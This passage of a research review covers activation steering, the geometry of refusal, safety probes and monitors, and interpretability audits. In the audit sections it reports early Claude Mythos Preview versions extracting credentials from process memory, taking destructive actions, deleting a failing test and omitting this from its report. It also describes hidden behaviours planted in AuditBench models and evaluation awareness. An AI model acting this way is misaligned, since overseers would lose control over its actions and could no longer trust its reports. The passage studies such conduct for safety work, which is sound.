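Curveball did better than linear steering in ten of the sixteen comparisons, tied in one and lost in five, though Raval and colleagues call the improvement consistent. It was clearly stronger on the two-option questions, but linear steering barely affected Phi's answers to these, so some of the large differences may reflect a weak baseline. For tone in Llama, linear steering won three of the four comparisons, by a wide margin for rudeness.

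The evidence that curvature explains the results is indirect. Raval and colleagues trained autoencoders on the activations and compared the length of the shortest path between two points with the straight-line distance between their compressed codes. A ratio other than 1 is supposed to indicate that the space is curved. As defined in the main text, however, the two lengths use different units, so a decoder that stretched a flat space by a factor of five would give a ratio of 5.

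When the researchers divided Llama's activations for corrigibility into clusters, the best straight direction differed from one cluster to another. A single global direction is therefore a compromise, whereas Curveball adjusts to the starting point. A set of local straight directions, like those in Shafran and colleagues' regions, might work as well.

### Honesty, tone and other targets without coordinates

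Curved methods need more data and more structure. Modell estimates that his probe could require tens of thousands of labelled examples for the largest models. Raval and colleagues generated 8,000 to 10,000 conversations for each target, and their method adds computation for every token the model writes. A spline needs fewer examples, but someone has to supply the values and, for sequences such as ages, their order. Wurgaft and colleagues have not yet tested refusal, sycophancy or persuasion, and their experiments cover only the next token.

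A researcher could have a model rate tone and use the ratings as coordinates, as Bigelow and colleagues did for emotions in stories. The shape would depend partly on the rating scale, and a smooth path along the shape would show only that the activations follow the ratings.

Some evidence suggests that pushing activations outside their usual range does harm, even when the shape of that range is unknown. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B towards psychopathy, power-seeking and ten other concepts. They measured the models' preference for the target concept separately from their ability to write a coherent and relevant answer. At low strengths, preference rose roughly in a straight line and coherence hardly changed. At higher strengths, preference levelled off and coherence declined. Xu and colleagues suggest that coherence declines because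 strong edits push activations away from a manifold on which later layers work reliably, and curves derived from this assumption fit the data well. But this explanation requires only that unusual activations make later layers less reliable, not that the target concept itself lies on a curve. It also implies that a straight line is adequate for small edits.

The broadest comparison so far gives little reason to prefer geometric steering for such targets. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, mostly with 500 concepts. It measured how clearly each method produced the target concept and how much it damaged fluency, knowledge, reasoning and safety. No activation-steering method expressed the concept more strongly than a written prompt without causing more side effects. One of the methods tested rotates activations without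 changing their length, which would correct the shortened vector on the ideal circle. Yang and colleagues did not test spline or Curveball steering, so a curved method might still do better. To show this, its advocates would need to test it on ordinary open-ended requests against both a well-tuned straight direction and a prompt.

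## Refusal: one direction or a region

A model's refusal of harmful requests is one of the many steering targets without a known order for a curve to follow. Refusal is still a useful case, because safety tools depend on it and researchers have tried to count its dimensions. Early work described it as a single direction, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Later work described refusal as a cone, the set of all points

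α₁b₁ + α₂b₂ + … + αₖbₖ, with every αⱼ ≥ 0

where each bⱼ is a direction that promotes refusal. The word "cone" suggests a geometric description, but this is the same kind of sum as in the linear representation hypothesis. A dictionary with k suitable features could describe every point in the cone. For refusal, then, the disagreement is mostly about how many directions a tool needs, and curvature hardly enters into it.

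### Protecting refusal during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model for a new task can weaken its refusals even when the training data are harmless. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, try to prevent this by protecting the cone. They extract it from the original model, freeze that model's weights, and train small edits to its activations that improve performance on the new task. Training minimises

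task loss + λ × average of ‖P(h′ − h)‖²

Here h and h′ are the activations before and after the edit, and P projects onto the space that the cone's directions span. Only edits inside that space add to the loss.

After conventional fine-tuning on medical questions, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 33% to 38% of the harmful requests in three benchmarks. With RefusalGuard it complied with 4% to 5%, and its accuracy on the medical questions was 77.5% instead of 79.2%. In a harsher test with harmful training data, all five models tested with RefusalGuard complied with less than 7% of harmful requests. The loss of accuracy was larger in this test, where Llama scored 67% on maths problems, compared with 76% after conventional fine-tuning.

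These results show that protecting the region preserves the behaviour, but they are weaker evidence that the region has to be a cone. P ignores the signs of the coordinates, so the method protects a flat subspace. One direction might also have captured much of what the four directions did in Llama. In the original model, the four coordinates of harmful requests have average shares of 26%, 25%, 24% and 25%. Each request's largest share averages 31%, not far above the 25% it would be if all four were equal. If the coordinates are positive, as the cone requires, the requests lie close to a line through the cone's centre.

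The extra coordinates helped show the damage. After fine-tuning without the penalty, the first coordinate's share rose to 46%, a loss of balance that could not be detected from one coordinate alone. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri compared RefusalGuard with other fine-tuning methods, but none of those methods protected only one direction, so we don't know how much the other three coordinates contributed.

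### Flat boundaries and cones

A safety classifier needs a boundary between safe and unsafe activations. Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, compared flat boundaries with cones on BeaverTails, a dataset that covers 14 categories of harm. In the flat version, a point z is safe if

φₖ · z ≤ ξₖ for every k

Each inequality is a plane with its own direction φₖ and threshold ξₖ, and a point that crosses any plane counts as unsafe. In Qwen2-1.5B, when the planes started in random directions, 5 to 25 per category worked best. The researchers then passed the activations through an SAE and started the planes at the centres of clusters of unsafe examples. With this change, two planes worked best for 10 of the 14 categories. In the larger Qwen3.5-9B, two worked best for 12, with accuracies between 95% and 99%.

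This does not show that harm is two-dimensional in the residual stream. An SAE's encoder contains a ReLU, so a flat plane among its features corresponds to a bent surface among the original activations. The researchers also kept adjusting the encoder while they trained the planes. Two was the lowest number they could have found, because the random trials began at two planes and the score they used to choose the number of clusters is undefined for a single cluster.

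The cone version gives each boundary a tip a, an axis φ of length one and an angle α. A point is unsafe if, for any cone,

(z − a) · φ − ‖z − a‖ cos α > 0

At 90 degrees the cosine is zero and the cone becomes a flat plane, so each cone boundary needs one more number than a plane, its angle. With 36 boundaries for all categories together, cones classified 95.6% of examples correctly and planes 94.0%. Averaged over categories, cones had a lower false alarm rate than planes (3.8% versus 7.9%) but missed slightly more of the harmful examples (5.7% versus 5.3%).

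Uehara and colleagues attribute the planes' lower accuracy to the unequal lengths of their directions, which the cone version corrects. This correction probably accounts for most of the gain, rather than the cone's shape. They also tried cylinders with the same correction. Training shrank most of the cylinders' radii to zero, so that classifier relied on flat boundaries, and it still reached 95.0% accuracy. The cone's shape may therefore add about half a percentage point on this dataset. They did not test the classifiers on adversarial requests, where the shape might matter more.

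### Many kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that are incomplete, beyond their abilities or better suited to a professional. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. In Gemma 2 9B, pairs of these directions typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, or angles of 53 to 66 degrees. Yet strengthening almost any of them made the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. An exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen-7B, which had almost no effect. The directions differed mainly in the wording they produced. For example, the direction for requests that treat the model as a person made it stress that it isn't human.

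Eleven distinct directions can act as one control if they share a component. Suppose each direction is the sum of two parts of equal length, one common to all 11 and one unique to that direction, with all the parts perpendicular to one another. Any two directions then have a cosine of 0.5, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with the common part. If only the common part affects refusal, adding any of the 11 directions pushes the model towards refusal by the same amount.

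SAE features support this explanation and help identify the parts. Joad and colleagues found a small core of features that recurs across the categories, and a longer tail tied to particular subjects or styles. Directions rebuilt from these features typically had cosines of 0.85 to 0.97 with the measured ones. The features are more informative than the angles here, because a cosine of 0.5 doesn't show what two kinds of refusal have in common.

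*EmoRSS* (2026) combines the two descriptions by selecting the SAE features whose directions are closest to the refusal direction and using the subspace they span. The method can represent more than one direction, but it leaves out any refusal feature nearly perpendicular to the direction it starts from.

Mistaken refusals, such as declining to translate an alarming sentence, are less uniform than correct ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, found that one direction was enough for correct refusals, while the direction for mistaken ones changed with the task. The average directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of only 0.41. Explaining 80% of the variance in activations also took more PCA directions for mistaken refusals than for correct ones. That count is harder to interpret, because the activations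 also encode which task the model is doing.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, looked for the smallest number of directions that reliably controls a behaviour. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-3B, one direction was enough for refusals of harmful requests, but five were not enough for refusals in general, such as when an instruction tells the model to decline everything. Some of this difference may come from how they derived the directions. For harmful requests they compared prompts, while for general refusal they compared refusing and helpful replies to the same harmless question.

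### Recognition without refusal

A model can also fail to refuse because it hasn't detected the harm, and adding refusal directions won't fix that. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, compared 385 harmful requests with closely matched harmless ones in 18 languages, using Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B. They fitted a cone of five directions, mainly to English activations, and measured the margin by which each direction separated harmful from harmless requests. In Qwen, the first direction's margin was 9.7 in English and averaged 5.3 in the other languages. The other four had average margins near or below zero outside English. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that refusal is effectively one-dimensional across languages, but they fitted the directions to recorded activations and didn't test whether each one causes refusals.

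In the languages with the least training data, even the first direction barely separated the two kinds of request. For some of these languages, probes for harm did little better than chance in the late layers, so the problem arises before refusal. In languages with somewhat more data, probes could still detect harm, but the signal along the refusal direction was often too weak to trigger a refusal. The languages with the least data therefore need better recognition of harm, while the others need a stronger link from recognition to refusal. *HARC* (2026) proposes strengthening that link by coupling the directions for harmfulness and refusal, which diverge most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

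Recognition and refusal are also separate for unanswerable questions, such as the value of cot(−540°), which is undefined. Du and Hu (2026) studied 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*. A single direction distinguished impossible maths and coding questions from answerable ones with an average AUC of 0.939, yet the models often answered the impossible ones. The cosine between this direction and the refusal direction for harmful requests averaged 0.087, an angle of about 85 degrees. In the four cases tested, subspaces of five and ten dimensions also overlapped little.

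The recognition direction can affect the models' behavior. When Du and Hu added it to answerable questions, Mistral 7B treated them as invalid 33 to 35 percentage points more often than when they added a random direction. But the recognition and refusal subspaces were almost separate only after Du and Hu removed the 100 main directions along which answerable questions vary. In the full activation space, the average cosine was 0.24 and the highest was 0.78. They attribute most of that overlap to shared topic and format, which is plausible.

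### Why the counts disagree

Much of the disagreement about the dimension of refusal comes from counting different things. One direction can be enough to make a model refuse even when the activations of refused requests vary along many directions. Neither number determines how many boundaries a classifier needs.

The direction a researcher finds for harm also depends on how they turn each prompt into one vector. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) compares two methods at the same layer of four small models. One takes the largest value of each entry across the prompt's tokens, and the other uses only the last token. The resulting directions were 73 degrees apart, although each still detected harm well in vectors made by the other method. Someone who combined the two directions could conclude that harm has two dimensions, when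 part of the difference comes from the procedure.

Models also differ in how far instruction tuning rotates the harm direction. The rotation was 17 to 39 degrees in three model families but 73 degrees in Gemma 3. When Llorente-Saguer applied the original Gemma's direction to the tuned version, it detected 17.5% of harmful requests at a false-alarm rate of 1%, compared with 75% for a direction fitted to the tuned version.

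### What another dimension costs a monitor

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers have turned probes from diagnostic tools into active safety monitors. Probes need little extra computation because they reuse activations that the model has already computed. A probe with one direction b can't detect any change v perpendicular to b, because b · (x + v) = b · x. Ifebi and colleagues found that the subspaces for harm in English and in other languages with plenty of training data were 40 to 65 degrees apart, and that the angle approached 90 degrees for languages with the least training data. If harm lay along one direction in each language, an English probe would register 42% of an equally strong signal at 65 degrees and 9% at 85 degrees.

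Using more than one direction can help. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) finds that a safety check based on one average direction is strictly weaker than one that uses the whole subspace of harmless activations, and that the two can give different results. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses sets of 16 probes and flags a token if any probe in the set fires.

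Each added probe increases the chance of a false alarm. If 16 independent probes each flagged 1% of harmless inputs, together they would flag 15%. To bring the total back to 1%, each could flag only about one harmless input in 1,600, and setting a threshold that precisely takes thousands of harmless examples. Real probes overlap in the inputs they flag, and the 16-probe study trains its probes together so that harmless tokens pass all of them. Both should reduce the number of false alarms.

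Even a monitor that uses one direction needs a carefully chosen threshold. Llorente-Saguer fitted directions from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples, and these directions reached an average AUC of 0.982 across 12 models. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, they detected 79.7% of harmful requests. If 100 of every 100,000 requests were harmful, a monitor with these rates would catch about 80 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

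An extra dimension also helps little if it measures something other than harm. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) examined Qwen3Guard, a model that screens requests. Shifting its activations along a direction for how explicitly a request is worded raised the share of harmful requests it flagged from 26% to 91%. A shift of the same size along a direction learned from harmless text raised it to 70%. The researchers caution that testing one direction can't rule out information about harm elsewhere in the representation. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports that monitors reading harm from activations do no better than the model's own behaviour at the same false-alarm rate. The most useful test of an extra dimension is therefore how many harmful requests it catches that the model would have answered, at a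 fixed false-alarm rate.

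## Safety audits of released models: which descriptions auditors use

The designers of a monitor for harmful requests have already decided what it should detect. An audit, which is an investigation of a model for hidden or unwanted behaviour, often starts with a strange transcript and no theory of what caused it. A description of the model's internals is useful to auditors if it meets four requirements:

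- It helps them find variables they had not thought to look for.
- Its units have labels that a reviewer can read.
- It is cheap enough to apply to many transcripts.
- They can test its explanations by intervening on the model.

AI companies report many of their audits in system cards, long documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic's cards from the first half of 2026 show which descriptions its auditors used and what they found.

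### A false report in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes three methods for reading the model's internals. The auditors trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, drew attribution graphs for selected transcripts, and fine-tuned a copy of the model to take in a single activation and write a short text about its content. Anthropic first called this copy an activation oracle but later renamed it an activation verbaliser, because other researchers train their oracles to answer specific questions.

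In one test, the auditors gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features for bugs and deception were active, so the auditors suspected that the model intended to deceive. The attribution graph instead indicated that the model had computed 491 while reading the question, before it called the tool, and that a feature for "ends in 91" outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" on the tool's output. The deception features became active only after the model had written its answer, which suggests that the model registered the discrepancy, not that it planned to mislead anyone.

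The labels on the deception features may have been accurate, but the auditors needed the connections between features to see what caused the answer. A geometric account of the two numbers would have added little, because the auditors were trying to find out which of two answers the model copied, and the last digits were enough to tell them apart.

In another case, auditors started without a particular variable to suspect. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. One user wrote a despairing late-night message in English and got a reply in Russian. A feature for Russia became active before the message mentioned vodka, and the verbaliser described the text as probably translated from Russian. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that this clue led to the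 likely cause, which was faulty training examples that paired English translations of prompts with untranslated responses.

The auditors also tried to suppress the model's recognition that it was in a test. They made four steering vectors from contrasting prompts. One vector contrasted a description of a test with a description of an ordinary conversation, and suppressing it moderately increased misaligned behaviour. Suppressing the other three had much smaller effects. All four were reasonable candidates for a direction representing evaluation awareness, so either three of them largely failed to capture it or the concept takes up more than one direction. Suppressing the whole subspace that the four vectors span would help distinguish these explanations.

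### Aggressive actions in Claude Mythos Preview

In April, Anthropic described a larger investigation in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. The auditors again used SAE features and a verbaliser, and added vectors for emotions and personality traits. Neither card lists manifolds or block dictionaries among its recurring interpretability methods.

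Auditors also used features to monitor the model during training, since this took little enough compute to be practical. An automated pipeline first found features for a list of concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). For each sampled transcript, it recorded the highest activation of each feature and flagged the transcript if that value was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. People reviewed the most worrying groups. In one flagged transcript, a feature for strategic manipulation was active while the model searched the file system for the grading criteria, which it eventually found.

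This meets the requirement for scale but depends largely on the auditors' initial list, which they extended with features they noticed while studying individual transcripts.

The most detailed findings concern aggressive actions by early versions of the model. In one session, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit a signed change, but it had no signing credentials. When the user said it had done this before, the model searched the files for credentials and finally tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active at several points, most strongly when the model proposed tools for reading that memory.

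To test the feature's role, the auditors steered the model with the feature's direction and sampled new continuations. Subtracting the direction reduced the search for credentials, and the model pursued the task by ordinary means. Adding a moderate amount also reduced the search, because the model stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused to continue. In some other settings, moderate additions made the bad action more common and stronger ones suppressed it.

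Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the action and disapproval of it. At low strength, the feature makes the idea of the action more prominent, and at high strength the disapproval dominates. The auditors tested this by comparing the feature's direction with their emotion vectors. The ten most similar emotions were all negative and intense, and the top three, "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", each had a cosine of 0.13. That is far above the 0.01 or 0.02 typical of two random directions in several thousand dimensions. But each emotion still accounts for less than 2% of the squared length of the feature's direction, so the steering results are better evidence for the explanation.

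A readable label isn't enough to predict what steering will do. From the label "unsafe and risky code", an auditor would expect adding the direction to make the model more reckless, but strong steering made it refuse instead. It isn't clear whether a geometric description would have predicted this. The later layers might respond differently to low and high values along one line, which is compatible with an ordinary feature. Or a strong edit might push the activation into a region where activations rarely occur without steering. Auditors could tell which by checking whether the model also tends to refuse when the feature reaches the same strength without steering.

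A second experiment covered many destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. The auditors cut real transcripts just before the action and let the model continue with different edits to its activations. Vectors for calm, positive emotions reduced deliberation and made destructive actions more common. Vectors for frustration, paranoia, and traits such as caution and perfectionism had the opposite effect. In unedited transcripts, activations for positive emotions were also stronger just before destructive actions than before harmless pauses for thought.

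The investigation came closest to a geometric description when the auditors sorted their emotion vectors by whether the emotion is pleasant. Pleasantness is one axis of the map that Bigelow and colleagues compared with Llama's representations of stories, but the auditors needed only the two ends of that axis, not a curve.

Features were less useful for explaining where the behaviour came from. The causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training, so the auditors couldn't attribute a change in behaviour to a feature becoming stronger or weaker. They sometimes did better by searching the training data for key phrases from the transcript.

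The SAE also seems to have missed the concept of being graded. In one training episode, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and did not mention this in its report. The verbaliser's descriptions referred to a grader on about 10% of the tokens, although the model never wrote about one. The auditors found SAE features for rule-breaking but none for awareness of a grader, and suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned one. They did not test whether this awareness affected the model's behaviour.

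In June, Anthropic reported a similar pattern in Claude Mythos 5. The model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions, and interpretability analyses indicated that it represented these actions as transgressive while carrying them out.

### Describing an activation in words

The verbaliser is half of a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a method that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published in May. Like an SAE, an NLA compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a passage of text, so the auditor doesn't have to choose between features and manifolds before examining an activation.

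Both halves start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of a word and writes a description. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that produced h, reads the description and outputs an estimate ĥ. The researchers first train both halves on summaries of text written by Claude, because without this step the verbaliser produces nonsense. They then train the reconstructor to reduce the error ‖h − ĥ‖² and use reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to small errors. They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

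1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. The first stage reaches about 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions in several ways. On five tasks where they knew what information an activation should contain, the descriptions generally became more informative during training, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification task, accuracy for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. They also checked whether the descriptions carried a hidden code between the two halves. Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its points or translating it into French reduced the reconstruction score only a little, so most of the information seems to be in the text's ordinary meaning.

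No one can observe whether a model truly suspects it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. The researchers therefore changed how likely the model should be to suspect a test and checked whether the descriptions changed accordingly. They compared tests with real use, steered the model towards or away from awareness, and rewrote test prompts to be more realistic. Measured awareness changed in the expected direction in each case, though some effects of rewriting were within the noise. The researchers measured awareness in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven where the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

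The main weakness of the verbaliser's descriptions is that they often contain false details, and this did not improve with training. For a passage about Korean historical records, the description named a source that does not appear in the passage. Statements about general themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and a claim that recurred across neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true. But the researchers could only check claims against the model's input text. That method doesn't work for claims about the model's reasoning, which auditors care about most.

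Auditors can steer a model by editing a description of its activation. In one test, Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a carrot, which it would normally end with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit references in the description to a mouse, ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the activation. The edit worked about half the time. In another test, Opus 4.6 gave even numbers when asked for odd ones, because its instructions included a formula that rewarded even answers. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description led to more odd answers. The second test is better evidence that the description captured something the model used, because the edit didn't name the new answer.

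An NLA's descriptions are readable but omit the shape of a representation. An NLA might describe a line of text as nearly full, but it would not reveal that the character count lies on a rippled curve or how attention heads compare it with the line width. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that NLAs currently give no insight into the geometry of representations or the algorithms a model uses. NLAs are also slow, and an SAE or a linear probe can scan far more text. An NLA produces about 500 tokens of description for each activation, so the researchers consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

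The NLA had a clear advantage in one simulated audit. The target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to exploit supposed biases in the model that scores its answers, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. An AI agent had to discover that the target knew it was exploiting such biases. Agents with an NLA could do this without access to the target's training data. SAEs didn't reliably help. They had features for individual biases, including chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The NLA's success depended on the layer, since one trained later in the network mentioned specific biases but not their common cause.

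### AuditBench

One target is too few to rank auditing tools. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026) released 56 models with hidden behaviours, all based on Llama 3.3 70B. The 14 behaviours include flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. The harsher method, KTO, also penalised confessions.

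An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each tool. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any described the hidden behaviour. The table gives the success rates Sheshadri and colleagues report for several conditions.

| Extra tool | Access to internals | Success rate |
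|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Forcing the start of an answer, with a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| Summaries from another automated auditor | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box, meaning they use only the model's inputs and outputs. Most of their benefit comes from a second model that generates many varied prompts for the agent. Without the second model, the three tools did no better than ordinary chat.

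Tools that read or edit activations helped with only some targets. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession, success averaged 46.9% across five such tools, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models that had learned from conversations and had the same training against confession, both rates were about 34%. After KTO training, the tools did three to four percentage points worse than chat. SAEs gave little benefit for any type of target.

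One exception was a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation. The agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, and in 8 of 16 when it also had an SAE. The SAE features related to governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. But with two of the black-box tools, it found the bias in 15 of 16 runs.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can reveal the right evidence without helping the agent. One model had a hidden habit of writing code that passes specific tests without solving the problem. The SAE showed closely related features, for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked generic questions about coding and puzzles. Replacing the features with a well-fitted manifold would not fix this failure, because the agent had trouble forming a hypothesis from the evidence.

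### Behaviour that nobody planted

AuditBench's models acquired their behaviours through narrow fine-tuning, which may leave traces that are easier to find than those of ordinary training. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) therefore studied unexpected behaviour already present in several open models. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the error in only 1 of 30.

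The researchers collected many such experiments and asked AI agents to predict whether a given change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. Some agents had only the transcript, while others could also consult an SAE, an NLA or an activation oracle that answers questions. None of the three tools improved the predictions, and this result held with agents from three companies.

The tools' output often included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The NLA's output explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the claims where the change did alter the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues let agents read activations but not edit them, because editing could have come close to running the experiment the agents were supposed to predict. The result therefore doesn't count against attribution graphs or steering, which did the most to explain cause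 and effect in Anthropic's audits.

### Choosing tools by results

Google DeepMind's interpretability team is associated with the pragmatic view that researchers should choose tools by how well they perform on safety tasks. On this view, whether a network is really made of features or manifolds matters to an auditor only if the answer helps them find or fix more problems. Barez and colleagues list pragmatic interpretability as one of six orientations in the field, alongside an ambitious one that aims for complete mechanistic understanding.

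The results so far favour starting with varied prompts, then using features or an NLA to suggest hypotheses that prompting misses. They give no reason to start with manifolds. But this ranking depends on which proxy task researchers use in place of a real audit. NLAs helped agents investigate one deliberately trained model but did not help predict naturally occurring behaviour. Barez and colleagues list how well such proxy tasks represent real ones as an open problem in the field.

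Geometric descriptions would have several drawbacks in an audit. Curve fitting needs known values, and nobody has a scale for deception or for a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Block dictionaries avoid this problem, but a block takes more work to describe fully than a single feature does. Coverage is also uncertain, because the larger of Dalili and Mahdavi's two language models is about a tenth the size of AuditBench's targets. Most of the extra work would fall to reviewers. The audit need not use much more compute, since a trained block dictionary needs about as much as an SAE to encode activations.

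Geometric descriptions could help auditors where features fail. If a dictionary splits a variable into several features with misleading labels, an auditor may not notice that they belong together. AuditBench's SAE tool could make this worse, because it discards tokens whose active features do not share an obvious theme. This removes noise, but it might also remove evidence of a manifold whose features have unrelated labels.

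Blocks might also detect states that fall between features. Suppose a state lies halfway between two perpendicular features in the same plane. Each feature reaches only 71% of the strength it would have if the state pointed directly along it, so both could stay below the thresholds of a monitor like the one for Mythos Preview. A block would measure the state's full length. Using blocks could therefore reduce the number of missed concepts, but there is no evidence that they would have found the missing grader feature, whose absence the auditors attributed to the size of the SAE.

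None of these studies directly compares features with manifolds in an audit. AuditBench, the NLA audit and the prediction experiment all included SAEs, but none gave the agent a manifold or block tool. AuditBench's models and agent are public, so researchers could make this comparison by training an SAE and a block dictionary with the same number of directions on Llama 3.3 70B, labeling both with equal care, and giving each to the same agent.

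Most of AuditBench's behaviours, such as flattery, have no obvious continuous variable behind them. One exception is growing drastically more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Agents that read summaries describing this rise directly mistook it for sycophancy. A plot showing the model's activations moving steadily in one direction from turn to turn might have prevented that mistake. But a plot of a single enthusiasm feature's strength might have worked just as well, so the comparison should include both.
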